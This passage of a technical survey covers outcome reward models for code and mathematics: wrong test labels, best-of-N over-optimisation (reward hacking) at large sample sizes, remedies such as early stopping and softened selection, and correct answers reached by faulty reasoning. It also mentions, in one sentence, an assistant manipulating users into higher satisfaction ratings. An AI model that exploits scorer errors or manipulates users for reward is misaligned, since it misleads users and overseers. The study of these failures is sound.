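Although the averages don't show it, the combined selector lowered GPT-5's score on VerilogEval-v2, from 85.9% of problems solved with a single answer to 84.0%. A strong generator leaves little room for improvement, so a few selection errors are enough to make best-of-N worse than a single answer.

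Grouping also reduces the effect of the judge's inconsistency. The judge gave different scores to two correct candidates for the same problem in 15% of pairs on VerilogEval-v2 and 27% on ResBench. It also scored exact copies of the same code differently in 5% and 16% of pairs, respectively, because it samples its verdicts. The combined system gives candidates with identical test results one group score, so these differences matter less when it chooses a group.

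Outcome labels can also train a scorer that consists of ordinary code. In *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), a language model writes a few Python checks for a type of task, compares their results with labelled outputs and revises the checks where they go wrong. The final set has one to six checks, which a person can read. The paper uses F1 to measure how well the checks identify correct LiveCodeBench answers. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers accepted. With GPT-5.4 writing the checks, F1 rose from 47.4 to 79.6 over the revisions. The final score is optimistic because the search used the same labelled answers to choose the final set. The same checks scored 78.7 on a different model's answers, which suggests that they were not fitted only to patterns in the first model's answers. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the revisions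 brought no improvement.

### Scorers for coding agents

A coding agent works on a whole software project instead of one function. It reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, and its candidate is a set of changes to the project. The outcome label records whether the project's tests pass after those changes. An ORM can score the candidate from the changes alone or from the full record of the agent's steps.

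Running the tests is much harder for a software project than for a contest problem, because each project needs its own environment with the right libraries and settings. This makes it more attractive to use a scorer that reads code without running it. Ma and colleagues list SWE-RM (2025), a reward model for software-engineering agents, and CodeRanker as methods that score candidates without execution. Venkatkrishna and colleagues expect such scorers to be most useful where running code is difficult, but they trained and tested theirs on contest problems. Their results may not carry over to changes that span many files, where the fault can lie in code the agent didn't change.

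### Tests that accept wrong programs

An ORM trained on test results inherits the errors in the tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* measured how often passing programs were wrong. For each dataset, the developers took 50 problems that their 1-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and checked one passing program for each by hand. Of these programs, 60% were wrong on APPS, 30% on HumanEval and 62% on the original version of CodeContests. These rates come from sampling between 200 and a million programs per problem, which gives wrong programs many chances to pass.

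Adding tests and dropping problems with too few tests reduced the share of accepted programs that were wrong to 4% in CodeContests. New tests came from slightly changing existing inputs, for example by increasing a number or swapping characters, and running 30 correct human solutions on them. A changed input was kept only if all 30 solutions gave the same output. But 46% of accepted programs were still either wrong or too slow for the contest's time limit.

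More tests don't always help, because many of them may check the same thing. A hundred tests on odd-length lists would not expose a median function that fails only on even-length ones. APPS had about 21 tests per problem and HumanEval about eight, yet APPS accepted twice as large a share of wrong programs. However, the APPS problems are harder, and the model had more attempts at them.

Ma and colleagues give an example from a newer benchmark, where the task is to remove neighbouring pairs from a list and maximise the total difference within the pairs. Two programs passed every test, but on the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96 one returned 159 and the other 167. The second program did not require the numbers to be neighbours when they were removed. Incorrect programs that pass every test also make selectors harder to evaluate, since a selector gets the same credit for choosing one of them as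 for choosing a correct program.

### Tests that reject correct programs

A test can also be wrong or require something the problem doesn't specify. For example, a hidden test for the median task might require 2 for [1, 2, 3, 4] because its author wanted the lower middle value but didn't say so. Every program that returns 2.5 would then fail. Correct programs can also fail when a problem has several valid outputs and the test accepts only one.

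OpenAI found many tests that reject correct solutions when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects, in February 2026. According to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these had such tests, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The rate among the other 362 is probably lower, because models are more likely to fail a problem if its tests reject correct solutions. A training set that takes its labels from the tests of real projects could easily have the same fault, though the audit didn't measure the error rate in any scorer's training data.

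Model-written tests often reject correct programs. When Yang and colleagues compared their generated tests with the benchmarks' own, the generated tests passed only 13% of incorrect programs on VerilogEval-v2 and 7% on ResBench, but they also rejected 47% and 50% of correct ones. Tests written by GPT-5 rejected 40% and 59% of correct programs. Because of these false rejections, Yang and colleagues' system adds the pass rate to a program's score instead of discarding every program that fails.

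### What a scorer learns from faulty labels

Random label errors do less damage to best-of-N than these rates suggest. Let q be the probability that a program is really correct, given its text. Suppose the tests accept a wrong program with probability a and reject a correct one with probability r, whatever the program looks like. The label is then 1 with probability

(1 − r)q + a(1 − q) = a + (1 − a − r)q.

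An ideal scorer trained on these labels outputs this value instead of q. With a = 0.13 and r = 0.47, a program with q = 0.9 gets 0.49 and one with q = 0.5 gets 0.33. These scores are too low and too close together, but the better program still ranks first, as it does whenever a + r is below 1. The scorer needs more training data to learn the smaller differences, and its scores no longer work as probabilities for deciding when to decline to answer.

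Errors in tests are rarely random. If a median problem has only odd-length tests, every program that returns the middle element of the sorted list is labelled correct, and the scorer learns to treat this as a correct solution. Labelling more programs with the same tests reinforces the error. Other problems can correct it if their tests cover even lengths, which is another reason to train on many different problems.

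The effect of wrongly rejecting a correct program depends on the training loss. If a faulty test rejects every attempt at a problem, a scorer trained on individual labels learns that all of them are wrong, including the correct ones. A scorer trained on pairs learns nothing from that problem, because there is no accepted program to pair with the rejected ones. But if a few programs happen to meet the test's unstated requirement, the pairwise loss trains the scorer to rank them above correct programs that follow the problem as written.

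Developers can catch some of these errors before training by running the tests on programs whose correctness they know. For *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna and colleagues kept a problem only if its tests accepted more than 90% of the correct human submissions and rejected more than 90% of the incorrect ones. Ma and colleagues ran several reference solutions on each new input and discarded the input if too few agreed on the output, since disagreement often means the problem has more than one valid output. Both checks need human solutions, which contest sites have for most problems but ordinary software projects usually lack.

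## Why more samples can stop helping or do harm

Adding candidates never lowers coverage, but each new candidate is another chance for the scorer to overrate a wrong answer. The accuracy of best-of-N can therefore level off or fall while coverage keeps rising.

### When the scorer only accepts or rejects

Suppose a scorer can only accept or reject. It accepts a correct candidate with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and the system returns one of the accepted candidates at random. A single candidate is correct and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. An accepted candidate is therefore correct with probability

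pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

N does not appear in this formula. Extra samples make the scorer more likely to accept at least one candidate, but they do not make an accepted candidate more likely to be correct. The table uses t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. If the scorer rejects every candidate, the system returns one of them at random.

| Candidates | Accuracy, p = 0.2 | Coverage, p = 0.2 | Accuracy, p = 0.01 | Coverage, p = 0.01 |
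|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 66% | 89% | 6% | 10% |
| 100 | 69% | over 99.9% | 8% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 69% | over 99.9% | 8% | over 99.9% |

When the scorer accepts a candidate, the odds that the candidate is correct rise by a factor of t/f, which is 9. At p = 0.2, the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. At p = 0.01, they rise from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of about 8%. The same scorer is therefore much less useful on hard problems, which are the ones that need many samples.

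Reducing false acceptances helps more than accepting the last few correct candidates. When 20% of candidates are correct (p = 0.2), halving the false acceptance rate f to 0.05 raises the accuracy limit from 69% to 82%, while raising the true acceptance rate t to 1 raises it only to 71%. At p = 0.01, f would have to be about 0.4% to keep the limit at 69%. These figures apply whatever causes the false acceptances, such as a test suite that misses a fault or a correct answer reached by wrong reasoning.

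For real scorers, f varies from problem to problem. If the usual mistake on a problem scores as high as the correct solution, t and f are equal for that problem, and accuracy stays at p however many candidates the system draws.

### The best correct score against the best wrong score

If the scorer only accepts or rejects, extra samples can stop helping but cannot do harm. They can do harm when scores take many values and the system always returns the highest-scoring sample.

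Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest score among the correct candidates beats the highest score among the wrong ones. Yano and colleagues analyse the method as a competition between these two maximum scores. If each candidate is correct with probability p, about pN of the N candidates are correct and (1 − p)N are wrong. Both groups grow with N, so both maximum scores move into the upper tails of their distributions. At large N, accuracy therefore depends on how the scorer rates a few unusual candidates and hardly at all on how it rates typical ones.

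The effect of the second sample is easy to work out. Let q be the probability that a random correct candidate scores higher than a random wrong one. With two candidates, the system succeeds if both are correct, or if one is correct and it scores higher:

accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p)q.

Suppose a model samples two independent answers, each correct with probability p, where p is between 0 and 1. If exactly one is correct, the scorer picks it with probability q. The chosen answer is then correct with probability p² + 2p(1 − p)q, which is greater than p exactly when q is above one half. At p = 0.2, a scorer with q = 0.7 raises accuracy from 20% to 26%, and one with q = 0.4 lowers it to 17%.

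As N grows very large, the limit of accuracy depends only on the upper tails of the score distributions. Accuracy tends to 100% if correct candidates dominate the highest scores and to zero if wrong ones do. Combining this limit with the behavior at small N gives four patterns.

| Effect of the second sample | Limit at very large N | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 100% | Steady improvement |
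| Hurts | 100% | A fall, then a recovery |
| Helps | 0% | A rise, then a fall |
| Hurts | 0% | Steady decline |

The third pattern is *over-optimisation*, which many papers call reward hacking. It is the hardest to notice in advance, because a test with a small N shows only the improvement. In a borderline case, the two tails match closely and accuracy settles between 0% and 100%.

Even when accuracy approaches 100% with an imperfect scorer, it usually does so slowly. With oracle selection at p = 0.2, going from 10 to 100 samples cuts the failure rate from 11% to about two in ten billion. Yano and colleagues show that with an imperfect scorer, the failure rate typically falls only as a power of N. For example, suppose correct and incorrect candidates have bell-shaped score distributions with the same mean, but the correct candidates' scores are 1.2 times as spread out. Taking ten times as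 many samples then divides the failure rate by a little under three.

### Bell-shaped scores

The Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, gives a simple condition for over-optimisation. The highest of m draws from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly

μ + σ √(2 ln m).

The highest reward score among N candidates is roughly the mean score plus the standard deviation times a factor that grows with N. This factor is about 2.1 for ten candidates, 3.0 for a hundred and 4.3 for ten thousand. If correct candidates have a higher mean score but wrong ones have a larger standard deviation, the top-scoring candidate is more often correct when N is small, but eventually more often wrong as N grows.

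Yano and colleagues estimate where this happens by setting the two maximum scores equal:

μ_c + σ_c √(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w √(2 ln n),

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. Solving for n gives

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

With a gap of 1 between the means, n* is about 259 if the gap between the standard deviations is 0.3, about 7 if it is 0.5, and over 250,000 if it is 0.2, which is more samples than almost anyone would draw. Because the ratio of the gaps is squared inside an exponential, a small error in measuring either gap can change n* greatly.

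The point where the two maximum scores meet is a crossover scale, not the best number of samples. The table gives numerically calculated results for correct scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, wrong scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3, and p = 0.2.

| Candidates | Median winning score | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 37% | 89% |
| 20 | 2.5 | 38% | 99% |
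| 100 | 3.3 | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 16% | over 99.9% |

Accuracy peaks at around 20 candidates, far below the n* of 259. A peak below n* is expected, because the correct side's lead must shrink for some time before it disappears. The formula also assumes equal numbers of correct and wrong candidates. Yano and colleagues found that n* agreed well with the best N in simulations with Gaussian scores, but in this example it is more than ten times too large.

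Accuracy falls because, beyond a certain score, higher-scoring candidates are less likely to be correct. In this example, the probability that a candidate is correct rises from 16% at a score of 0 to 40% at 2.5, then falls to 29% at 4 and 5% at 6. Drawing more candidates pushes the winning score past the range where this probability is highest. If the probability kept rising with the score, more samples could never make best-of-N worse.

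An ideal outcome reward model has this property because its score is the probability that the solution is correct. A trained scorer may have it on average but lack it on a particular problem, which matters because best-of-N chooses among solutions to one problem at a time.

### Tests on real scores

Yano and colleagues ran their tests on samples from Brown and colleagues' *Large Language Monkeys*, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH, CodeContests and MiniF2F, a set of competition problems for formal proof. Six open reward models scored the answers. Yano and colleagues simulated best-of-N by drawing N of the 10,000 answers, 1,000 times for each N.

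Correct answers had a higher average score than wrong answers in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher average and wrong answers' scores had the larger spread. If scores are Gaussian, this combination makes accuracy rise and then fall as the number of samples increases.

Accuracy over the whole collection still rose. With the smallest scorer, Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model, it went from 32.6% at 32 candidates to 37.3% at 8,192, a gain of less than five points for 256 times as many samples. Meanwhile, the gap to oracle selection often widened. On the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, accuracy fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. A benchmark's average accuracy can therefore improve while accuracy on some of its problems falls sharply.

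One reason the 71% figure probably overstates the danger is that n* can be too large to reach in practice. On MATH problems with answers from Pythia-12B, an older open model, n* was about 40 for a scorer called RAMO, based on its average gaps. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scorer on the same answers, the standard deviations were so close (4.36 and 4.47) that the formula gives no practical limit. These estimates use averages over many problems, so they are only a rough guide.

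The other reason is that very low scores raise the standard deviation without affecting which answer best-of-N picks. RAMO's scores for wrong GSM8K answers were much more spread out than its scores for correct ones, but the longer tail was at the low end. A Gaussian was also often a poor fit. With Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scorer on the Pythia answers, the Gaussian passed a standard test of fit for 41% of the correct groups and only 9% of the wrong ones.

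The six scorers ranked at the top of RewardBench 2, a general reward-model benchmark, and were not trained specifically to predict whether a solution is correct. A scorer trained on outcome labels might be more reliable at the highest scores, but these results don't show whether it would be.

### Over-optimisation in earlier work

The direct evidence from an outcome reward model is old. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K fell when their model chose from more than 400 solutions. They suggest that a wider search eventually turns up "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". These are ordinary errors, not deliberate deceptions, that the model happens to score too highly, and a larger sample contains more of them. Sampling 100 solutions, as they usually did, gave most of the benefit with much less computation.

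Much of the later work studies this problem with a substitute for the ground truth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats one fixed reward model as the ground truth and trains other reward models to imitate it from its preferences. Researchers can then use an imitating model to select samples and measure how the fixed model scores them.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used this design with 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 general instructions. In some runs, the true score rose and then fell as N grew. In others, the imitation was so poor that any selection lowered the true score. The imitations had only 44 million parameters, and in some runs a quarter of their training labels were deliberately wrong, so these results provide little evidence about how early a good scorer would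 fail.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why good average accuracy does not prevent this. They cite several earlier reports of over-optimisation at large N, including one by Stroebl and colleagues (2024). Let ε be the scorer's typical error, the square root of its average squared error over the generator's answers. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, and with scores between 0 and 1, the shortfall of best-of-N from a target is at most about

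C/N + ε√N.

The first term falls as N grows because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. C measures how rare good answers are, and equals 1/p if the target is a random correct answer. The second term grows with N because best-of-N selects for extreme scores, and the scorer's few large errors are concentrated among those scores.

Even a scorer with a small average error can make best-of-N less accurate as N grows. In a hypothetical example, the generator is correct 20% of the time, and the scorer gives 0.99 to every correct candidate and 0 to almost every wrong one. However, one candidate in a thousand is wrong and scores 1. The scorer's root-mean-square error is only 0.032. Best-of-N is right 97% of the time with 20 candidates, 90% with 100, and only 37% with 1,000, because a larger sample is more likely to include a wrong candidate that scores 1, which is then selected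 over every correct one.

The bound gives an optimal N of the order of (C/ε)^(2/3), which is 29 here, while the true best is 24. The close match is partly luck, since the bound leaves out constants and covers the worst case. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases, even with the ideal N, best-of-N has a larger shortfall than other methods could achieve. This is because N has to be both large enough to find good answers and small enough to avoid the scorer's worst mistakes.

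### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to limit N. A developer can measure accuracy at several values of N on problems with known answers and use the best one. This sets the same N for every problem, but the example scorers above show that the best N depends on how scores are distributed, which differs between problems.

Yano and colleagues propose a rule that decides for each problem without knowing any answers:

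1. Draw at least 32 candidates and score them.
2. Fit two Gaussians to the scores, and treat the one with the higher mean as the correct candidates and the other as the wrong ones.
3. If the lower group has the larger spread, compute n*.
4. Stop once the number of candidates drawn reaches n*, and return the highest-scoring one. Otherwise draw more and fit again, up to a fixed maximum.

The table compares this rule with ordinary best-of-N at a maximum of 8,192 candidates. All figures except those in the last column are percentages of correct answers.

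| Scorer | All problems, no stopping | All problems, stopping | Hacking cases, 32 candidates | Hacking cases, no stopping | Hacking cases, stopping | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7B | 37.3 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 28% |
| Skywork, 4B | 37.5 | 37.6 | 25.2 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 21% |
| Skywork, 8B | 39.5 | 39.4 | 15.7 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1 RB2, 8B | 34.3 | 35.0 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 | 32% |

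The stopping rule mainly saves computation, since it hardly changes overall accuracy. On the hacking cases, it roughly doubled accuracy for three of the four scorers, but drawing only 32 candidates would have given higher accuracy for all four. So the rule must often stop too late or not at all, as expected if n* tends to overshoot the best N.

The rule also depends on correct answers having the higher mean score. If wrong answers have the higher mean and correct ones the larger spread, accuracy falls at first and recovers later, and the rule may stop sampling before the recovery. This combination occurred in 1.4% of cases. Yano and colleagues suggest stopping only when the two means differ by at least 1, which reduces these cases to 0.4%.

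A more basic problem is that the two groups may not separate correct answers from wrong ones. If each candidate has probability p = 0.01 of being correct, a set of 32 contains a correct answer only 28% of the time, so the fit will usually split wrong answers into two groups and label one of them correct.

### Softening the choice

Another approach is to draw many candidates but not always choose the one with the highest score. Softened best-of-N picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(λs), where s is the candidate's score. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. It can still pick a wrong candidate with an extreme score, but it no longer does so every time.

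In the Gaussian example above, softening works best at λ = 1.45, where accuracy settles at about 34% as N grows. Best-of-N reaches 38% with 20 candidates but only 16% with 10,000. Softening is safer at large N but slightly worse than best-of-N with a well-chosen N. No rule that uses only these scores can exceed 40% accuracy, because even at the most favorable score, a candidate has at most a 40% chance of being correct. Going higher would require a better scorer or other information, such as votes or test results.

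Khalaf and colleagues provide a way to choose the setting, called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of candidates with both their scores and their true quality, which for mathematics and code could be correctness labels. It first replaces each score with its percentile u, between 0 and 1. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so this loses nothing, and the winner's percentile has the known density N u^(N − 1). If r(u) is the share of candidates at percentile u that are correct, then

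accuracy = ∫ r(u) N u^(N − 1) du.

HedgeTune searches for the N at which the average quality of the returned answer stops rising. For softened selection, it tunes λ, which controls how strongly selection favours high scores. It searches for the λ at which score and quality are uncorrelated among the candidates the system would return. Favouring high scores more strongly than this no longer improves the average answer.

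The accuracy curve seems able to turn more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one turning point, whatever the true quality looks like. For example, if the correct candidates are those between the 80th and 95th percentiles, plus the top 0.01%, the formula above gives an accuracy of 15% with one candidate, 49% with ten, 2% with 200 and nearly 100% with 100,000. A method that finds one turning point could therefore stop in the wrong place, so plotting the whole curve is safer.

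The first test of the method used 60,000 summaries of one text and a scorer deliberately made unreliable for its highest scores. When 5% of the summaries were affected, softened selection improved average quality by 10% over best-of-N from about 50 candidates onwards. In the tests on general instructions, it avoided the fall at large N. Neither experiment involved mathematics or code. The method's setting is also chosen from labelled data for a whole set of problems, so it can be wrong for any one of them.

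Huang and colleagues use a more cautious rule, called inference-time pessimism. It has two steps:

1. Draw N candidates and find the threshold h for which the average of max(0, (s − h)/β) is 1. The developer sets β, and a larger value makes the rule more cautious.
2. Draw new candidates one at a time. Reject any that score below h, and accept each of the others with a probability proportional to s − h. Return the first one accepted.

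This limits how much selection can favour a rare answer. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and their average is above β, the system returns any given answer at most 1/β times as often as the generator writes it. At β = 0.1, if the generator makes a particular mistake once in a thousand attempts, the system returns that mistake at most 1% of the time, however large N is.

For the invented scorer with rare errors, the threshold is about 0.49. The system returns one of the first candidates to score above this threshold, and that candidate is correct 99.5% of the time, compared with 37% for best-of-N with 1,000 candidates.

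The rule works well in that example because the errors are rare. If wrong candidates with high scores are as common as correct ones, the rule has the same problem as an accept-or-reject scorer. β is also hard to choose because the best value depends on the scorer's error and on how rare good answers are, and the developer may not know either. The second step can require up to N more candidates.

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with the pessimistic rule on GSM8K, using a general preference reward model and several generators. Best-of-N improved at first and then lost accuracy as N grew, while the pessimistic rule did not decline. Their theory guarantees only a minimum level of performance, so a system that starts above that level can still get worse.

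### Adapting the rule to each problem

The best degree of caution differs between problems. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) sets it for each problem from the distribution of the highest scores. The method selects cautiously when many candidates score close to the maximum, but strongly favours high scores when they are rare, because a cautious rule would seldom pick the few outstanding candidates.

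The method first rescales the scores to between 0 and 1. It takes the K highest, where K is about √N, and measures how much closer they are to 1 than the next score down:

κ = (1/K) Σ ln( (1 − s_(K+1)) / (1 − s_(i)) ),

where s_(i) is the i-th highest score. For K = 2, scores of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.80 give κ = 1.84, while 0.85, 0.82 and 0.80 give 0.20. The method then computes α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value of κ, and picks a candidate with probability proportional to

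[1 + (α − 1)s/T]^(1/(α − 1)),

where T is a temperature. When α is close to 1, this is the exponential weight of softened best-of-N. When α is 2, it is the straight line 1 + s/T. The difference is large. At T = 0.1, the exponential rule makes a candidate scoring 0.9 about 55 times as likely to win as one scoring 0.5, while the linear rule makes it only 1.7 times as likely.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, MATH and the mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They used three generators with 2 to 7 billion parameters, four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, best-of-N and softened best-of-N typically gained accuracy and then lost some of it. Accuracy under the linear rule stopped improving early but did not fall. The adaptive method reached a higher peak accuracy than the linear rule and avoided the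 later decline seen with the two best-of-N methods.

Measurements of κ are noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates, and many systems sample fewer than that. The developer also has to choose κ₀, K and T. κ describes all the candidates together and doesn't measure whether the highest-scoring ones are correct. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-N can keep improving even when extreme scores are common, as long as most of those scores belong to correct candidates. On an easy problem, for example, many candidates may score close to 1 because they are right. The adaptive method would then move towards the linear rule and return a low-scoring wrong candidate more often than best-of-N does.

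## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

In mathematics, an outcome reward model's training labels depend only on the final answer, so a solution in which two mistakes cancel out gets the same label as a sound one. Critics argue that these models learn to accept bad reasoning whenever it ends in a right answer, and that best-of-N then returns this reasoning to the user.

For example, the face-mask solution described earlier reaches the correct answer, 12, despite containing the statement "there are 2 days in a day". Uesato and colleagues call this a *trace error*, meaning at least one wrong step in a solution whose final answer is correct. The criticism holds only if trace errors are common and a scorer trained on outcome labels doesn't give lower scores to solutions that contain them.

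### Trace errors on grade-school problems

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had people check the steps of GSM8K solutions with correct final answers, using 200 problems for each system. The table shows the percentage of these solutions that contained a trace error.

| Generator | Majority vote | ORM selection |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 12.1 | 3.7 |
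| Few-shot, then reinforcement learning | 19.8 | 12.4 |

These figures are averages over raters who often disagreed. For the supervised model with majority vote, the rate is 4.8% if both raters must find an error and 18.0% if one is enough. With ORM selection, the corresponding rates are 0.6% and 8.3%.

The few-shot generator, which produced the face-mask solution, had the highest trace-error rates. It had seen only five worked examples before reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct final answers, so little in its training favored steps that a person would accept. This supports the criticism of outcome rewards when they are used to train generators. But the ORM also learned from final answers, and using it to select solutions reduced trace errors for all three generators.

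The supervised model's trace error rate fell by about 60% when the ORM replaced majority voting, which is surprising given how the systems chose a solution. After a majority vote, the system returned a random candidate with the winning answer. With the ORM, it returned the highest-scoring candidate with the winning answer. If that answer is correct, all of these candidates have the same outcome label, so a scorer that reproduced the labels perfectly would give them all the same score.

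### How a scorer can be stricter than its labels

This fits the earlier finding that the ORM's predictions for individual steps agreed more often with human step labels (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that the ORM can detect a wrong step more easily than a wrong answer, which could explain the difference. Suppose that 20% of solutions with a garbled step like the one about days still reach the right answer, and that the ORM detects the bad step but can't determine whether 12 is correct. Its ideal score is then 0.2. The human label for the step is "wrong" and the outcome label is 1, so the score agrees with the human label but not the outcome label.

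This works only if the flaw usually leads to a wrong answer. If 95% of solutions with the same flaw came out right, the ideal score would be 0.95, and the scorer would barely penalise the flaw. The scorer must also have no other way to determine that the answer is right. A scorer that could solve the problem internally would rate the face-mask solution close to 1 despite the garbled step, so a more capable scorer could penalise bad reasoning less.

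Uesato and colleagues caution against extending their result beyond mathematics because bad behaviour in other fields can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant might manipulate users into reporting higher satisfaction, and a scorer trained on those reports would learn to favour manipulation.

### Wrong steps on harder problems

Even within mathematics, wrong steps lead to right answers much more often on hard problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions from twelve open models and asked experts with doctoral-level training to find the first wrong step in each. They kept a solution only if three experts agreed, and so discarded about 30%. Each problem set, including the olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, had equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

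| Problem set | Right-answer solutions that contain a wrong step | Solutions with a wrong step that reach the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 3% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 16% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 24% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 34% |

The last column follows from their counts. On Omni-MATH, 259 of the 500 right-answer solutions and all 500 wrong-answer solutions contained a wrong step, so 34% of the solutions with a wrong step (259 of 759) still reached the right answer.

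Wrong steps seldom lead to right answers on GSM8K, but they often do on olympiad problems. Outcome labels are still informative, because a scorer that could only detect flaws would ideally give flawed Omni-MATH solutions 0.34 and sound ones close to 1, and so would still rank the sound ones first. The gap shrinks as the generator gets more answers right. If 80% of its answers were correct and the share of correct answers containing a wrong step stayed the same, the ideal score for a flawed solution would rise to 0.67.

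An average over all flaws also hides differences between them. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the errors in the reasoning traces of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers.

| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
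| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming that a rule holds for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct answer after confused working that does not lead to it | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

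Cancelling digits nearly always gives a wrong answer, so an ORM can learn to penalise it from many failed examples. Guessing a rule from three cases probably works much more often in contest problems, where the answer tends to follow a neat pattern. An ORM would then learn to tolerate such guesses, although a mathematician would reject the argument. This explanation is a conjecture, because Mang and colleagues did not measure how often each flaw leads to a wrong answer.

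A model that takes a miracle step may be able to produce the answer without deriving it. Mang and colleagues made the model give a final answer with no working and looked at 64 of its most probable answers. The correct one was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was there for 83% of the problems on which the model had taken a miracle step, compared with 63% of those where its solution had other flaws. Mang and colleagues consider memorisation during pretraining a likely cause. A scorer built from a similar model might recognise the same answers and give a solution a high score for that reason, whatever its steps.

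Stronger models make these mistakes less often. On 32 problems where all of the small model's correct answers had used faulty reasoning, GPT-5's reasoning was faulty in 4 of 29 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 8 of 27 and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. The rates should be lower on ordinary problems, since Mang and colleagues chose these because they were easy to answer correctly with faulty reasoning.

### Selection from many candidates

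*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checked by hand whether best-of-N removes reasoning errors on harder problems. The study drew up to 256 candidates for each of 90 AIME problems and selected among them with Qwen2.5-Math's 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model. Accuracy generally rose with N, whether the study counted all correct final answers or only those reached by sound reasoning, but the gap between the two persisted at every N.

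The trace error rate depended heavily on the generator. It was higher for the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B than for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, mostly because Llama skipped steps or made logical errors. Wang and colleagues didn't test models that write long chains of thought. They also left out plain majority vote, so their results don't show whether the ORM chose sounder solutions than a random pick among those with the same answer, as it had on GSM8K.

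Trace errors inflate coverage more than they inflate best-of-N accuracy. With enough samples, a generator will sometimes reach the right answer by luck, and coverage counts a problem as solved if even one candidate is right. Wang and colleagues found that coverage was far above best-of-N accuracy when they checked only final answers, but that the gap was smaller when the reasoning also had to be sound. Mang and colleagues found that requiring sound reasoning lowered the small Qwen3 model's coverage of AIME 2024 at 1,024 samples by 31.2 points, to 26.7%. If the user needs a valid solution, a better selector can therefore improve results much less than answer-only coverage suggests.

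### Judging consistency

A scorer can penalise a bad step without understanding the problem. The claim that there are two days in a day is suspicious even to a reader who has not seen the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, 2025) tested how much scorers depend on such signs within a solution by removing parts of their input. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks when one of these scorers, an 8-billion-parameter ORM, chose among eight solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

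| What the ORM read | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 35.2 |
| Full solution, no question | 32.2 |
| Question and second half of the steps | 32.2 |
| Question and first half of the steps | 32.6 |
| Full solution with a question from another problem | 24.0 |
| No selection | 24.8 |

Best-of-N selection added 10.4 points, and about 70% of that gain remained when the ORM was not shown the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent more than whether it answers the question. That conclusion may be too strong. Solutions usually repeat the important numbers from the question, and giving the ORM a mismatched question eliminated the gain, so the ORM did use the question when it had one.

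The result for the first half of the steps is evidence against the charge. The ORM kept three-quarters of its advantage without the later steps, which included the final answer, so it must have relied heavily on the quality of the early steps, as Uesato and colleagues suggested. But a coherent solution can still depend on a false assumption, and this test can't show whether the ORM would detect it.

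When a reward model writes out its reasons, researchers can compare them with the reasons people give. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) ranks reward models by how well the two match. The rankings on general preference data and on creative writing were similar, but neither tests mathematical reasoning.

### Proofs

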